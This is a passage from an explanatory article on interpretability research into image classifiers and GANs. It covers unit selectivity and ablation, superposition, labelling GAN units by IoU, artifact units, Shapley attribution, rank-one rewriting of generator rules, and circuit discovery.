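selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)
```

A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, one that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Morcos and colleagues then ablated each unit by setting its activation to zero and measured how much worse the classifier became.

Removing more selective units did not generally cause more damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to cause less damage. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units caused no more damage than removing unselective ones.

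Bau accepts that removing one such unit barely changes a classifier's overall accuracy, but points out that it can considerably reduce accuracy on particular classes. One unit in a scene classifier responded to people wearing hats. Without it, the network became worse at recognising baseball fields and construction sites. Overall accuracy can hide such an effect because it averages over all classes. In a classifier with 365 equally common classes, losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points.

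In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues examined a layer of 512 units in a classifier of this size. They first measured how well it told ski resorts from other scenes, a task on which guessing would score 50%:

| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

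The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing just those four lowered ski resort accuracy to 64.0%. Across classes, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average.

These results partly answer the challenge from Morcos and colleagues by showing that a small set of units can be vital to one class and almost irrelevant to the rest. But each class in CIFAR-10 makes up a tenth of the images, so averaging can't easily explain the clearly negative correlation there. Redundancy might explain some of it. *Selectivity considered harmful* notes that when other researchers removed many units together, selectivity did seem to help.

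All of these ablations start with a trained network, so they cannot show whether it had to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalizing selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that their networks did not need selectivity, and that in some cases learning it made them perform worse. The paper suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring". However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selectivity is important for learning in the first few passes through the training data. Units might therefore be selective partly because of how the network learned, rather than because the finished network depends on them.

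### When do networks use superposition?

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce arrangements like the triangle without anyone designing them. They trained their compressing network on artificial data, varying how often features were active and how much each one counted towards the error. One version had 20 features and five neurons. When all the features were always active, the network kept only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones. A version without ReLU never stored more than five.

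With five features in two neurons, the way the network arranged the features depended on how often each one was zero. When each was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The networks also tended to place features that always appeared together at right angles, where they do not interfere, and features that never appeared together in opposite directions.

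Elhage and colleagues are cautious about applying these results to real networks. They chose the toy model's features themselves, so they knew what to look for. In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance, and they admit that even defining a "feature" is difficult. They also suspect that some of the neat geometry occurs only in the toy model.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports similar experiments with 1,000 features. The network represented most features either almost fully or hardly at all, and tended to represent the more frequent ones. The degree of superposition also changed with weight decay, a common training setting that pushes weights towards zero. Two networks with the same layout and data could therefore differ in how much their features overlap.

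Bereska and colleagues proposed a way to measure superposition in networks whose features nobody knows in advance. They first use a sparse autoencoder to estimate a set of features, then calculate each one's share, p, of the total activation. From these shares they compute an effective number of features, F, and divide it by the number of neurons, N:

```
F = exp( −Σ p log p )        superposition = F / N
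```

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, so if they occupy two neurons, the result is 2. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6 and the result is 1.3. A value above 1 means the features must overlap.

In toy models, where the right answer is known, the measure's correlation with that answer was 0.94. Networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks showed little or no superposition. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, superposition was highest in the early layers and then declined. Bereska and colleagues also trained classifiers on images altered to fool them, which is also called adversarial training but involves no generator. The effective number of features rose on simple tasks when the network had spare capacity, and fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. All of these figures depend on how well the sparse autoencoder finds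 the features, which is hard to check outside a toy model.

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove how much a network can gain from superposition. Their network matches that of Elhage and colleagues, except that it has no bias and uses an odd power, such as the cube, instead of ReLU. Let d be the number of neurons and p the probability that a feature is active. Without superposition, the network can reduce its error by an amount proportional to p × d, compared with always outputting zeros. With superposition and a cube, the reduction can be proportional to p × d³, provided that there are more than d³ features and each is active less than about once in d³ cases. For ten neurons, d is 10 and d³ is 1,000, though the proof doesn't specify the constants that multiply them.

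The cube helps for much the same reason that ReLU helps in the triangle. If two directions overlap by 0.3, cubing shrinks the interference to 0.027 but leaves the active feature's reading at 1. Without a non-linearity, overlap brings no comparable gain. For more common features, the upper and lower limits in the proof differ, so the size of the gain is still unknown.

### From classifiers to generators

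The experiments on random directions, rotation and selectivity all used image classifiers, and the work on superposition used toy networks, classifiers and a small language model. None of this work establishes how a GAN stores windows and stoves. A classifier's unit responds to something already in the image, but a generator's unit helps produce the image, so a polysemantic one would help draw several unrelated things.

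Some of the reasons for superposition could also apply to a generator, which has a limited number of units and must draw many objects that appear in only some pictures. If it behaved like the toy networks, objects that seldom appear in the same kitchen would be the most likely to share units. However, the kitchen generator uses a leaky ReLU, which would remove less of the interference. In the triangle, it would turn each unwanted reading of −0.5 into −0.1 instead of zero, leaving later layers to deal with the remainder.

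Elhage and colleagues also explain why some parts of a network may be harder to read than others. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to line features up with neurons. The leaky ReLU in the generator's convolutional layers could do the same. Nothing similar acts on the latent numbers. They come from a Gaussian distribution, and if that distribution has the same spread in every direction, we could rotate all the latent vectors and undo the rotation in the first layer's weights. The new generator would make the same range of kitchens, but its 200th latent number would have a different effect, so little in training favors giving that number a meaning of its own.

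The GAN experiments give direct evidence that examining one unit is often not enough. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. In their 2020 study, unit 314 of the kitchen generator usually had a higher activation when the picture contained a large window. But the generator also drew windows in some kitchens where unit 314 did not activate, so tracing those windows back to that unit would not explain them.

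## What do individual units in a GAN do?

Unit 314's "window" label comes from a method that Bau and colleagues introduced in *GAN Dissection* and revised in their 2020 study. They first look for units whose activations coincide with a type of object in the generated image, a step they call dissection. This shows only a correlation, since a unit could be active wherever there are windows without helping to produce them. So they also intervene by setting units to chosen values and measuring how much of the object appears or disappears.

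### Matching a unit to an object

A unit in layer 5 has a 16-by-16 grid of activations, while the picture has 256 by 256 pixels. Bau and colleagues stretch the grid to the size of the picture and mark the places where the activation is above a threshold. They compare the marked area with the part of the picture that shows, for example, a window. Nobody has outlined the objects in generated pictures by hand, so they get the outlines from a segmenter, a network that other researchers had trained on labelled photographs to identify what each pixel shows.

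The measure of overlap is the one that Bau and colleagues had already used on classifiers, the shared area divided by the area that either covers. Its name is intersection over union (IoU):

```
IoU(u, c)  =  E| (r_u > t) AND s_c(x) |  /  E| (r_u > t) OR s_c(x) |
```

Here r_u is the stretched grid of unit u, t is the threshold, and s_c(x) is the set of pixels in picture x that the segmenter assigns to concept c. The bars denote area, and E denotes an average over many random pictures. If a unit's marked area covers 6% of the average picture, windows cover 10%, and the two overlap on 4%, they cover 12% together and the IoU is 4/12, or 0.33. Each unit takes the label of its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.05 in the 2018 study or 0.04 in the 2020 study.

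The two studies also set the threshold t differently. In 2020, Bau and colleagues marked the top 1% of each unit's activations for every concept. This keeps the scores for large objects low, as the top 0.5% does in the classifier study. In 2018, they chose a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept, the one that made the marked area most informative about the object. They measured this by dividing the mutual information between the marked area and the object's area by their joint entropy. This ratio is 1 if each area determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

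### Which units match something?

In layer 5 of the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues found that 19 of the 512 units matched a whole object, such as an oven or a chair, 41 matched part of an object, six matched a colour and one matched a material, for a total of 67 units (13%). The segmenter could recognise 335 kinds of object and 1,452 kinds of part, but the other 445 units matched none of them well enough to count.

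Some of the 41 "parts" may be less natural than the word suggests, because Bau and colleagues' list included the top, bottom, left and right halves of every object as well as named parts such as legs. A unit could therefore qualify by matching the top half of an oven. Still, the units did more than match a fixed pattern of pixels. In a dining-room generator, one unit had an IoU of 0.34 with tables that differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint.

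The concepts that units match depend on the training photographs. Kitchen generators had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, while a conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies. Several units often matched the same concept. For example, 65 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator matched sofas.

What a unit matches also depends on its layer. In the first layer of the living-room generator, almost no units matched anything, though two weakly matched ceilings. Matches with objects were common from layer 4 to layer 7, and from layer 10 onwards the units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. Someone tracing a signal from the latent vector would therefore pass through several layers of mostly unlabelled units before reaching one labelled "sofa".

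Bau and colleagues also asked people to name the units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. For each unit, five to nine people looked at the pictures where it activated most strongly, with the relevant patches highlighted, and described the patches in one or two words. For 201 of the 512 units, at least half of the answers used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". The other 311 units had no agreed name. Some may be polysemantic, but others may have a single function that is hard to describe in two words.

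The segmenter labeled 154 of those 201 units. Its label matched the word people had used for 104 of them, and most of the other labels were close, such as "ottoman" instead of "sofa". When Bau and colleagues showed the segmenter's labels to a second group of people, most raters accepted 149 of them. This high acceptance rate applies only to units that people had already found easy to name.

### Do the labels survive checking?

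The segmenter can only detect the categories on its list. One living-room unit was active on the white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of some pictures. People recognised the pattern at once, but the segmenter had no category for it and left the unit unlabelled. Counts such as 67 out of 512 could therefore be too low.

They could also include false matches, because the segmenter makes mistakes. On labelled photographs, its average IoU with the correct outlines was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These averages cover many classes, so it may do better on common objects such as sofas. Distorted pictures also cause false matches. In an older GAN trained on bedrooms, some units appeared to match "sky", "ground" and "building". Bau and colleagues removed such labels by leaving out units that were most active in the pictures that looked least like real photographs.

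Bau and colleagues compared successive versions of Progressive GAN. Letting the discriminator see how varied a batch of images was increased the number of different concepts that units matched by more than 40%. Rescaling the activations at each position then increased the number of matching units by 19%. They take this as a sign that better generators have more interpretable units, but some of the increase may have come from the segmenter, because the pictures also became more realistic and so easier to segment.

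A more basic question is whether IoU is a good way to score a label at all. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scoring methods, mostly drawn from earlier work on vision and language models. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary unit that is active for pictures of pets. Its test set has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so it is active for the first three and inactive for the rest:

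| Proposed label | Share of active pictures that fit | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who looked only at the pictures that activate the unit would think "animal" was as good a label as "pet". IoU gives "animal" a lower score because it also counts the three animals that did not activate the unit.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on the scores used to judge a unit's label. In the first, they took the unit's best label and randomly deleted half of the places where the concept was marked as present, which makes the concept too narrow. In the second, they added random marks until the concept was twice as common, which makes it too broad. A sensible score should fall in both checks. IoU fell for 93.6% of units in the first and 99.8% in the second. Scoring a label only on the inputs that activate the unit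 most strongly passed the first check, but in the second the score didn't fall for any unit.

So the choice of IoU holds up, at least on the models they tested, which did not include GANs. The figure of 201 units is less well supported because the people who named the units saw only pictures that strongly activated them. Bau and colleagues found a case where this misled people. After seeing 20 pictures, people called one unit "sofa", but over a sample of 1,000 pictures it was more often active on ceilings.

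IoU has its own weakness, because it records only whether each activation is above the threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how reliably each method ranked the right label above wrong ones, using units whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. IoU scored 0.81 out of 1, while correlation, which uses the full range of activations, scored 0.88. A generator's later layers also receive the full range, so an activation below the threshold can still affect the picture.

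Even a unit whose label fits well can predict the labeled object imperfectly, as unit 314 shows. Bau and colleagues compared 800 generated kitchens in which windows took up more than 5% of the picture with 800 in which they did not. They predicted a large window whenever the unit's highest activation exceeded 8.03, and were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a real association for one unit out of 512, but the prediction was still wrong for more than one kitchen in five. Bau and colleagues suggest that other units could be drawing the windows that appear when unit 314 is inactive.

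### Forcing units off and on

To test whether units cause an object to appear, Bau and colleagues stop the generator at one layer, change the activations of chosen units, and then run the remaining layers to produce the image. They either ablate the units, as in the classifier experiments, or "insert" them by setting their activations to a high value, k. In 2018, they set k to each unit's average activation at places where the object appears, and in 2020 they set it to the threshold for the top 1% of the unit's activations.

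The difference between the two resulting pictures gives the average causal effect (ACE) of a set of units, U, on a concept, c:

```
x_a = f(0, rest)        the picture with U forced off
x_i = f(k, rest)        the picture with U forced on

ACE(U → c)  =  E[ s_c(x_i) ]  −  E[ s_c(x_a) ]
```

The function f stands for the later layers, "rest" for the activations left unchanged, and s_c for whether the segmenter detects the concept. E averages over random pictures and positions. If trees cover 30% of the picture with the units on and 8% with them off, the difference is 0.22. To compare common objects with rare ones, Bau and colleagues divide this difference by the object's usual coverage. If trees normally cover 20% of the picture, the effect is 0.22 / 0.20 = 1.1.

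Since most objects depend on several units, researchers have to choose which ones to force together. A layer of 512 units contains about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of 20, too many to test. In 2018, Bau and colleagues instead gave every unit a number between 0 and 1 that controlled how strongly the intervention applied to it. They started from the units' IoU scores, then used an algorithm to adjust all 512 numbers to increase the causal effect, with a penalty on large numbers to favour small sets. They kept the 20 units with the highest numbers. In 2020, they took the 20 units with the highest IoU for the object.

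The 2018 procedure is somewhat circular, because it uses the same segmenter to help choose the units and to evaluate the result. If the segmenter systematically misclassified some texture as leaves, the search could select units that produce that texture. However, the researchers could also see in the images whether the trees had gone.

### Trees that vanish and chairs that stay

In a generator trained on photographs of churches, Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 units in layer 4 that best matched trees. Across 10,000 random pictures, this removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. The buildings stayed the same, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before. The units' effect on trees is therefore fairly specific, and it is large for only 4% of the layer. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units can produce trees without these 20. The experiment shows that the 20 units together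 produce some of the trees, which is a weaker claim than the statement on the project's website that unit 365 of this layer "draws trees".

When a tree disappeared, a wall or windows often appeared in its place. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed more of the building than was visible, and that removing the tree uncovered it. The 11 layers after layer 4 could instead have filled the gap to match the surrounding wall once the tree signal was gone, in which case there was no hidden wall before the intervention. Checking whether units for walls and windows were already active at the tree's location before it was removed would help to decide between these explanations.

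Some objects were harder to remove than others. In a generator of conference rooms, ablating 20 units chosen for each kind of object removed most of the people, curtains and windows across 1,000 images. The same method made tables and chairs smaller and sparser but seldom eliminated them. Windows were easier to remove from conference rooms than from other scenes. In bedrooms, they were about as hard to remove as chairs were in conference rooms, and in some scenes the generator replaced them with similar-looking objects such as paintings.

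Bau and colleagues suggest that this depends on how much choice the generator has. A conference room can do without curtains but hardly without chairs. They add that building codes require windows in bedrooms, so nearly all the training photographs would include them. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because it ablated 20 units for every object. In the living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas. If 60 units in a layer helped to draw chairs, ablating 20 would leave 40 that could still draw them. Both explanations could be true, since objects that appear in almost every photograph might also end up with more units. Ablating every unit that matches chairs would show whether the limit of 20 was the problem.

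Ablation sets a unit to zero, but the leaky ReLU in Progressive GAN allows negative activations, so ablating a unit that is usually slightly below zero increases its activation a little. Setting 20 units to zero across the whole picture may also create a combination of activations that no latent vector would produce. If an object disappears, this shows that the later layers depend on those units, but part of the effect might come from giving those layers an unfamiliar input.

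### Doors on buildings but not in the sky

Insertion is a stricter test because it can show whether a few units are enough to produce an object where there was none. Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units in layer 4 of the church generator to turn on at a single position in the layer's 8-by-8 grid. This changes only 20 neurons, and the position corresponds to a block of about 32 by 32 pixels in the final image.

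A door appeared in suitable places. Its size, angle, material and style matched the building, although the 20 forced values were the same each time. These values must therefore represent something closer to "put a door here" than a picture of a particular door, and the rest of the activations determine what the door looks like.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues repeated the insertion at every position on the grid in 10,000 random pictures and counted the new door pixels. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, but almost impossible to add to trees or the sky, because later layers suppress the signal there. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator has learned a structure that keeps doors out of places where they don't belong.

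The results show that the effect of the door units depends on their surroundings, but calling this a learned rule goes slightly beyond them. In ordinary church pictures, door units are active together with units for walls, and the later layers learned to turn that combination into a door. Forcing 20 door units on in the middle of the sky leaves the other 492 units at that position with their values for sky. There may be no latent vector that produces this mixture, so the generator may never have been trained to handle it. It could draw no door because it learned a rule against doors in the sky, or because its later layers learned nothing that would turn the mixture into a door. Bau and colleagues also mention that setting all the units at a position to their average values for an object tends to produce that object strongly, which suggests that the other 492 units matter a good deal.

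Switching units on or off changes a GAN's images reliably enough to be useful. Bau and colleagues built GAN Paint, a program with brushes for objects such as doors, trees and domes. Each brush switches 20 units on or off wherever the user paints. When someone painted a dome over a church's steeple, the generator replaced the steeple with a dome and adjusted the pixels around it. A user can therefore control what a GAN draws without knowing how its later layers work.

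### Units that spoil the picture

Some units go with visible defects, or artifacts, such as smears and distorted shapes. To find them, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in layer 4. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 units whose pictures had noticeable defects. The researchers then ablated those 20 and compared the results with the original pictures and with the effect of ablating 20 random units. They measured image quality by FID and also asked people whether the altered pictures looked more realistic than the originals:

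| Units removed | FID (lower is better) | Altered picture preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The comparison with random units rules out the possibility that removing any 20 units would help. However, Bau and colleagues calculated FID from 10,000 pictures chosen because they strongly activated the artifact units, so these pictures were likely to have defects. A random sample would presumably improve less. The size of the improvement also differs between their publications, so the direction of the result is more dependable than the exact figures. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports a drop in FID from 52.87 to 32.11, compared with 52.27 after removing random units.

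They also tried to find artifact units automatically. For each unit, they generated 200,000 pictures, selected the 10,000 that activated it most and calculated the FID of that selection. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were among the 20 that people had picked.

One reason for the mismatch is that FID compares whole collections of images. Ten thousand flawless pictures of the same type of church would get a poor score, because real churches are more varied. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) reports a possible example in layer 6 of a church generator. Unit 134 had the fifth-worst FID of 512 units, yet the pictures that activated it looked natural.

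Tousi and colleagues instead looked for the defects themselves. They labelled 2,000 generated images by hand as normal or defective and trained a classifier to distinguish them. They then used a heat map to mark the parts of each defective image that most influenced the classifier's decision, and calculated each unit's average IoU with those parts. By their count, defects affected 16.8% of the church pictures, 38.7% of faces and 40.9% of bedrooms.

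Ablating the 20 units with the highest scores removed a shadow that the FID method had handled less well. But neither method could repair a hole in a church wall or an error in its texture. Tousi and colleagues then grouped units by the kind of defect they produced and found that each kind involved several units. Neither list of 20 included all the units behind the texture error. When they chose 15 units for that error by hand, ablating them repaired it.

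Removing more units was not a general solution. As Tousi and colleagues ablated more units, a stain in the corner of one picture shrank, but the trees and the church deteriorated. FID rose steeply with the number of units removed. The pictures that most activated some units had little in common, so removing one of these units to repair a defect could damage something else.

Some of the same researchers later tried to identify such units without a segmenter or hand-made labels. *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (2021) scores images using only the generator's internal values, which avoids errors from a second network. *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* (2022) links defects in images from StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, to a group of neurons in the generator's early layers, and repairs the images by setting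 the active neurons in that group to zero.

Tousi and colleagues got their best results by spreading the correction over several layers. In each early layer up to the sixth, they selected the 20% of units with the highest defect scores, about 100 out of 512. They reduced these units' activations instead of setting them to zero, with larger reductions for units with higher scores. On all three generators, for churches, bedrooms and faces, this gave a better FID than removing units from a single layer. This repair therefore involved hundreds of units, many of which also helped generate the parts of the picture without defects.

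## Can the joint work of many units be traced?

Ablating units one at a time can miss what they do if some of them are redundant. If units A and B can each draw a window alone, removing either one leaves the window in place. Removing both would reveal their role, but a researcher would first have to suspect that pair. A more general approach is to remove units in many combinations and average the results.

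### Dividing the credit

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, did this with the Shapley value, the method from game theory that gave each input half the credit in the earlier two-input example. Imagine starting with every unit off and switching them on one by one. A unit's contribution is the change in the output when it comes on. Because this depends on which units are already on, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

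```
contribution of unit i to the set S:   Δ(i, S) = V(S with i) − V(S)

Shapley value of unit i:   average of Δ(i, S) over all n! orders of the n units,
                           where S is the set of units switched on before i
```

V(S) is the output when only the units in S are on. Here it is 1 if the picture has a window and 0 if it does not. The table compares a window that takes both units with one that either unit can draw alone:

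| | Takes both units | Takes either unit |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither unit on | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only A or only B on | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both on | 1 | 1 |
| A's contribution if it comes on first | 0 | 1 |
| A's contribution if it comes on second | 1 | 0 |
| A's Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 1 | 0 |

Each unit scores one half in both columns for B, just as for A, although the mechanisms are opposites. In A, removing either unit gets rid of the window, while in B a researcher has to remove both.

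Averaging differently would not solve this. Shapley values add up to the whole output and give equal shares to units that contribute equally to every combination. Any method with those two properties must give A and B half each in both cases.

The interaction between the units, V(A and B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(neither), distinguishes the cases. It is 1 when both units are needed to produce the window and −1 when either is enough. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual scores cannot reveal such dependence. Their method can also measure pairs, but they left this for later work. The GAN they studied has almost two million pairs of units.

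### Removing teeth and eyes

That GAN was a DCGAN with 1,987 units in six layers that generated faces. Even ten units have 3.6 million possible orders, so Dixit and colleagues estimated the averages from a random sample of orders. They measured each unit's contribution to every pixel of 32 generated faces, which produced maps of how much the unit adds to or subtracts from each colour at each point.

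Units in the first layer contributed to large facial features, while units in later layers contributed to edges, textures and colour. This reverses the usual order in an image classifier, where early layers detect edges and later ones respond to larger features.

Dixit and colleagues then grouped units whose maps were strongly correlated. They ignored the sign of the correlation, so a unit that darkens the hair and one that lightens it could end up in the same group. When they removed whole groups, the faces changed in recognisable ways:

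| Group removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Brown hair | The person became blond |
| Blond hair | The person became brunette |
| Teeth | An open smile became a smile with closed lips |
| Eyes and teeth | The lips closed, but dark patches appeared around the eyes |

These results are example pictures without counts, so it is unclear how often each removal works.

Dixit and colleagues attribute the realistic closed lips to adversarial training, which taught the generator to make faces that could fool the discriminator. But ordinary GAN training never removes units from the generator. A simpler possibility is that the teeth units are already close to zero whenever the generator produces a closed mouth, so removing them would only recreate a normal state. Almost every face has eyes, so the generator would have no normal state with the eye units off. Recording the teeth units' activations in closed-mouth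 faces would test this explanation.

The Shapley scores also depend on abnormal states. The units come on in random order, so when a given unit comes on, on average half of the others are still off, which never happens when the generator makes an ordinary face.

Looking for units with large weights would be much quicker than running ablations. Dixit and colleagues tested this idea on small classifiers of handwritten digits by comparing each neuron's Shapley value with the average size of its incoming and outgoing weights. When training included no penalty on large weights, the two measures were almost uncorrelated in networks of up to about 50 neurons, which were barely enough for the task, but the correlation rose in larger networks. With a penalty, it was high at every size. Large weights therefore don't always indicate important neurons, although they did in many of these networks.

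The penalty also affected redundancy. In networks with 200 neurons, removing the 40 that contributed most lowered accuracy to chance if training had included the penalty, but only to 50% if it had not. Two networks with the same layout and task can therefore distribute the computation across their neurons very differently.

Dixit and colleagues say their method shows what each unit does but not how it does it. Neither a label nor a map of a unit's contributions shows how the unit works, so finding that out means studying the connections.

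### Following a door into the sky

Bau and colleagues partly addressed this question in the supplement to *GAN Dissection*. They knew that forcing door units on in the sky seldom produced a door. To find out what happened to the signal, they forced on the same 20 door units at different positions in layer 4 and measured how much each later layer changed. They divided each unit's change by the usual size of its activations, then averaged over the units in the layer.

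The small change at layer 4 grew in later layers and peaked at layer 12. At layer 14, the last before the colour output, the effect was larger around buildings than near trees and sky.

Some of the growth may come from the signal spreading sideways, since each 3-by-3 filter passes a change on to neighbouring positions. One position in layer 4 makes up less than 2% of the grid, but based on the layer shapes, it can affect about 35% of the grid by layer 12 if it isn't near an edge. A large average change therefore doesn't necessarily mean a strong door signal, and in the sky it might only be slightly different clouds.

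An average over a whole layer also can't identify the units that stop the door from appearing. An explanation at the level of units might be that some unit active in the sky has negative weights to the units that draw door frames. Bau and colleagues did not find such an explanation, and they list among their open questions why a door cannot be inserted in the sky and how the later layers suppress the signal.

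### Rewriting a rule

Researchers can also study connections by changing them. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treats one layer of a generator as an associative memory, which stores pairs of "keys" and "values" and returns a value when given its key.

The key is the list of activations at one position in the previous layer, such as the 512 numbers that occur where a church has a dome. The value is the pattern that the layer adds to its output in response, covering a block of 3 by 3 positions. If the layer has 256 units, the value contains 256 × 9 = 2,304 numbers. The weights form a table, W, with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, and each number in the value is a weighted sum of the key:

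```
v = W k
```

This is a different description of the same arithmetic. It is useful because similar places in different pictures have similar keys, so changing the value for the dome key can change domes in every picture the generator makes.

It is difficult to change the output for one key without changing the outputs for others, because keys overlap. Suppose keys had only two numbers, with (1, 0) for a dome and (0.6, 0.8) for a wall. The simplest edit changes the weights along the dome key. The wall's output then changes 60% as much as the dome's, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. If the edit follows the direction (1, −0.75) instead, the dome's output still changes by the full amount, but the wall's doesn't change, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0.

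Bau and colleagues derive a general formula for this direction:

```
d  = C⁻¹ k*           direction of the edit, for the chosen key k*
W1 = W0 + Λ dᵀ        new weights = old weights + edit
```

C records how the previous layer's activations vary together across many pictures. Multiplying by its inverse steers the edit away from directions that are common among other keys. Λ contains one number for each row of the table and determines the new value. The edit is called "rank-one" because every row changes by a multiple of the same direction, d. It can alter all of the layer's 1.2 million weights, but only 2,304 numbers need to be chosen.

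A real layer has to handle more keys than the previous layer has units, so no direction can avoid them all. The formula instead keeps the total disturbance as small as possible. Real layers also include non-linear steps, so an algorithm has to search for Λ.

The user only has to copy an object from one generated picture, paste it into another and mark a few similar places. In one example, the user pasted a rider's helmet onto a horse's head and marked the heads of some other horses, and the generator drew horses with hats. An edit to StyleGAN2 took about eight seconds.

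Bau and colleagues compared their edits with two less restricted ways of changing the weights, using 10,000 pictures for each test. They measured unwanted changes in the rest of the picture with LPIPS, a learned score that is zero for identical images:

| Test | One layer, restricted direction | One layer, any direction | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dome pixels correctly changed to spires | 92.0% | 80.7% | 41.2% |
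| Unwanted change | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Dome pixels correctly changed to trees | 48.7% | 41.3% | 10.2% |
| Unwanted change | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Smiling faces (78.4% before the edit) | 84.4% | 90.9% | 85.8% |
| Unwanted change | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The restricted edit always disturbed the rest of the picture least. It also changed the most domes, although it added fewer smiles than the other methods.

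They also compared the rank-one edit with ablating units. Of 1,000 church pictures from StyleGAN2, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had text at the bottom, apparently copied from stock photographs. Ablating the 30 units that best matched the text removed all the watermarks in the middle but left six at the bottom. Ablating 60 left four and began to distort the churches. A rank-one edit removed all the watermarks and text with little other change, even though its target was a picture that the 30-unit ablation had repaired. The units that produced the text evidently affected other parts of the pictures too, and changing one direction removed the text with less effect on those parts than ablating whole units.

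The most ambitious edit changed the relationship between two objects in different parts of the picture. In a kitchen generator, adding a window to the wall also adds reflections to a shiny table. Bau and colleagues made 15 pairs of kitchens that were identical except for bright windows, then searched for an edit that would swap the bright and dim reflections. Changing one direction in one layer reversed the relationship, so adding windows made the reflections weaker. The evidence is a set of example pictures, as it was for the removed teeth.

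### Does changing a rule mean understanding it?

*A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) states that such results clearly show the generation process and help to open the black box. The edits do reveal something about the generator, because the dome edit also worked in pictures that the user had not seen. The activations at different domes must therefore share something that distinguishes them from those in the rest of the church.

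But a successful edit shows only that the edited layer can control the reflections. The generator may calculate them in a different layer. Suppose one layer calculates how much light comes through the window, a second uses this to set the brightness of the table, and a third passes the result on. Reversing the signal in any of the three would reverse the relationship between windows and reflections.

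The method is useful partly because the person making the edit doesn't have to understand the rule. They choose the places to change, and an algorithm finds the numbers. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applies the method to image classifiers, and researchers still use it this way. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that fails to recognise cars with wooden wheels. An edit can link wooden wheels to the activations for "car" even if nobody knows how the classifier recognises other cars.

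A better test of understanding would be to predict what an edit will do. The edit that turned domes into trees failed for about half of the dome pixels. Someone who knew how the generator drew domes should be able to predict where it would fail.

### Circuits in other networks

The misplaced door still lacks an explanation in terms of a circuit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal set of neurons in a network, together with the weighted connections between them, that is responsible for a given task. Most recent work on circuits concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text.

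The basic technique is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from a slightly different input, and measures how the output changes. Researchers can do the same to a single connection. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that works backwards from the output and discards every connection whose replacement makes little difference. On a task where the language model GPT-2 Small has to judge which numbers are greater than a given number, the program kept 68 of 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

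That is about 0.2% of the connections, but a small circuit does not necessarily explain most of the behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, but they cite no study for this range. They also distinguish sufficient circuits, which can produce the behaviour alone, from necessary ones, without which the behaviour gets worse. If A and B are redundant, so that either can draw the window, a circuit containing only A is sufficient but not necessary.

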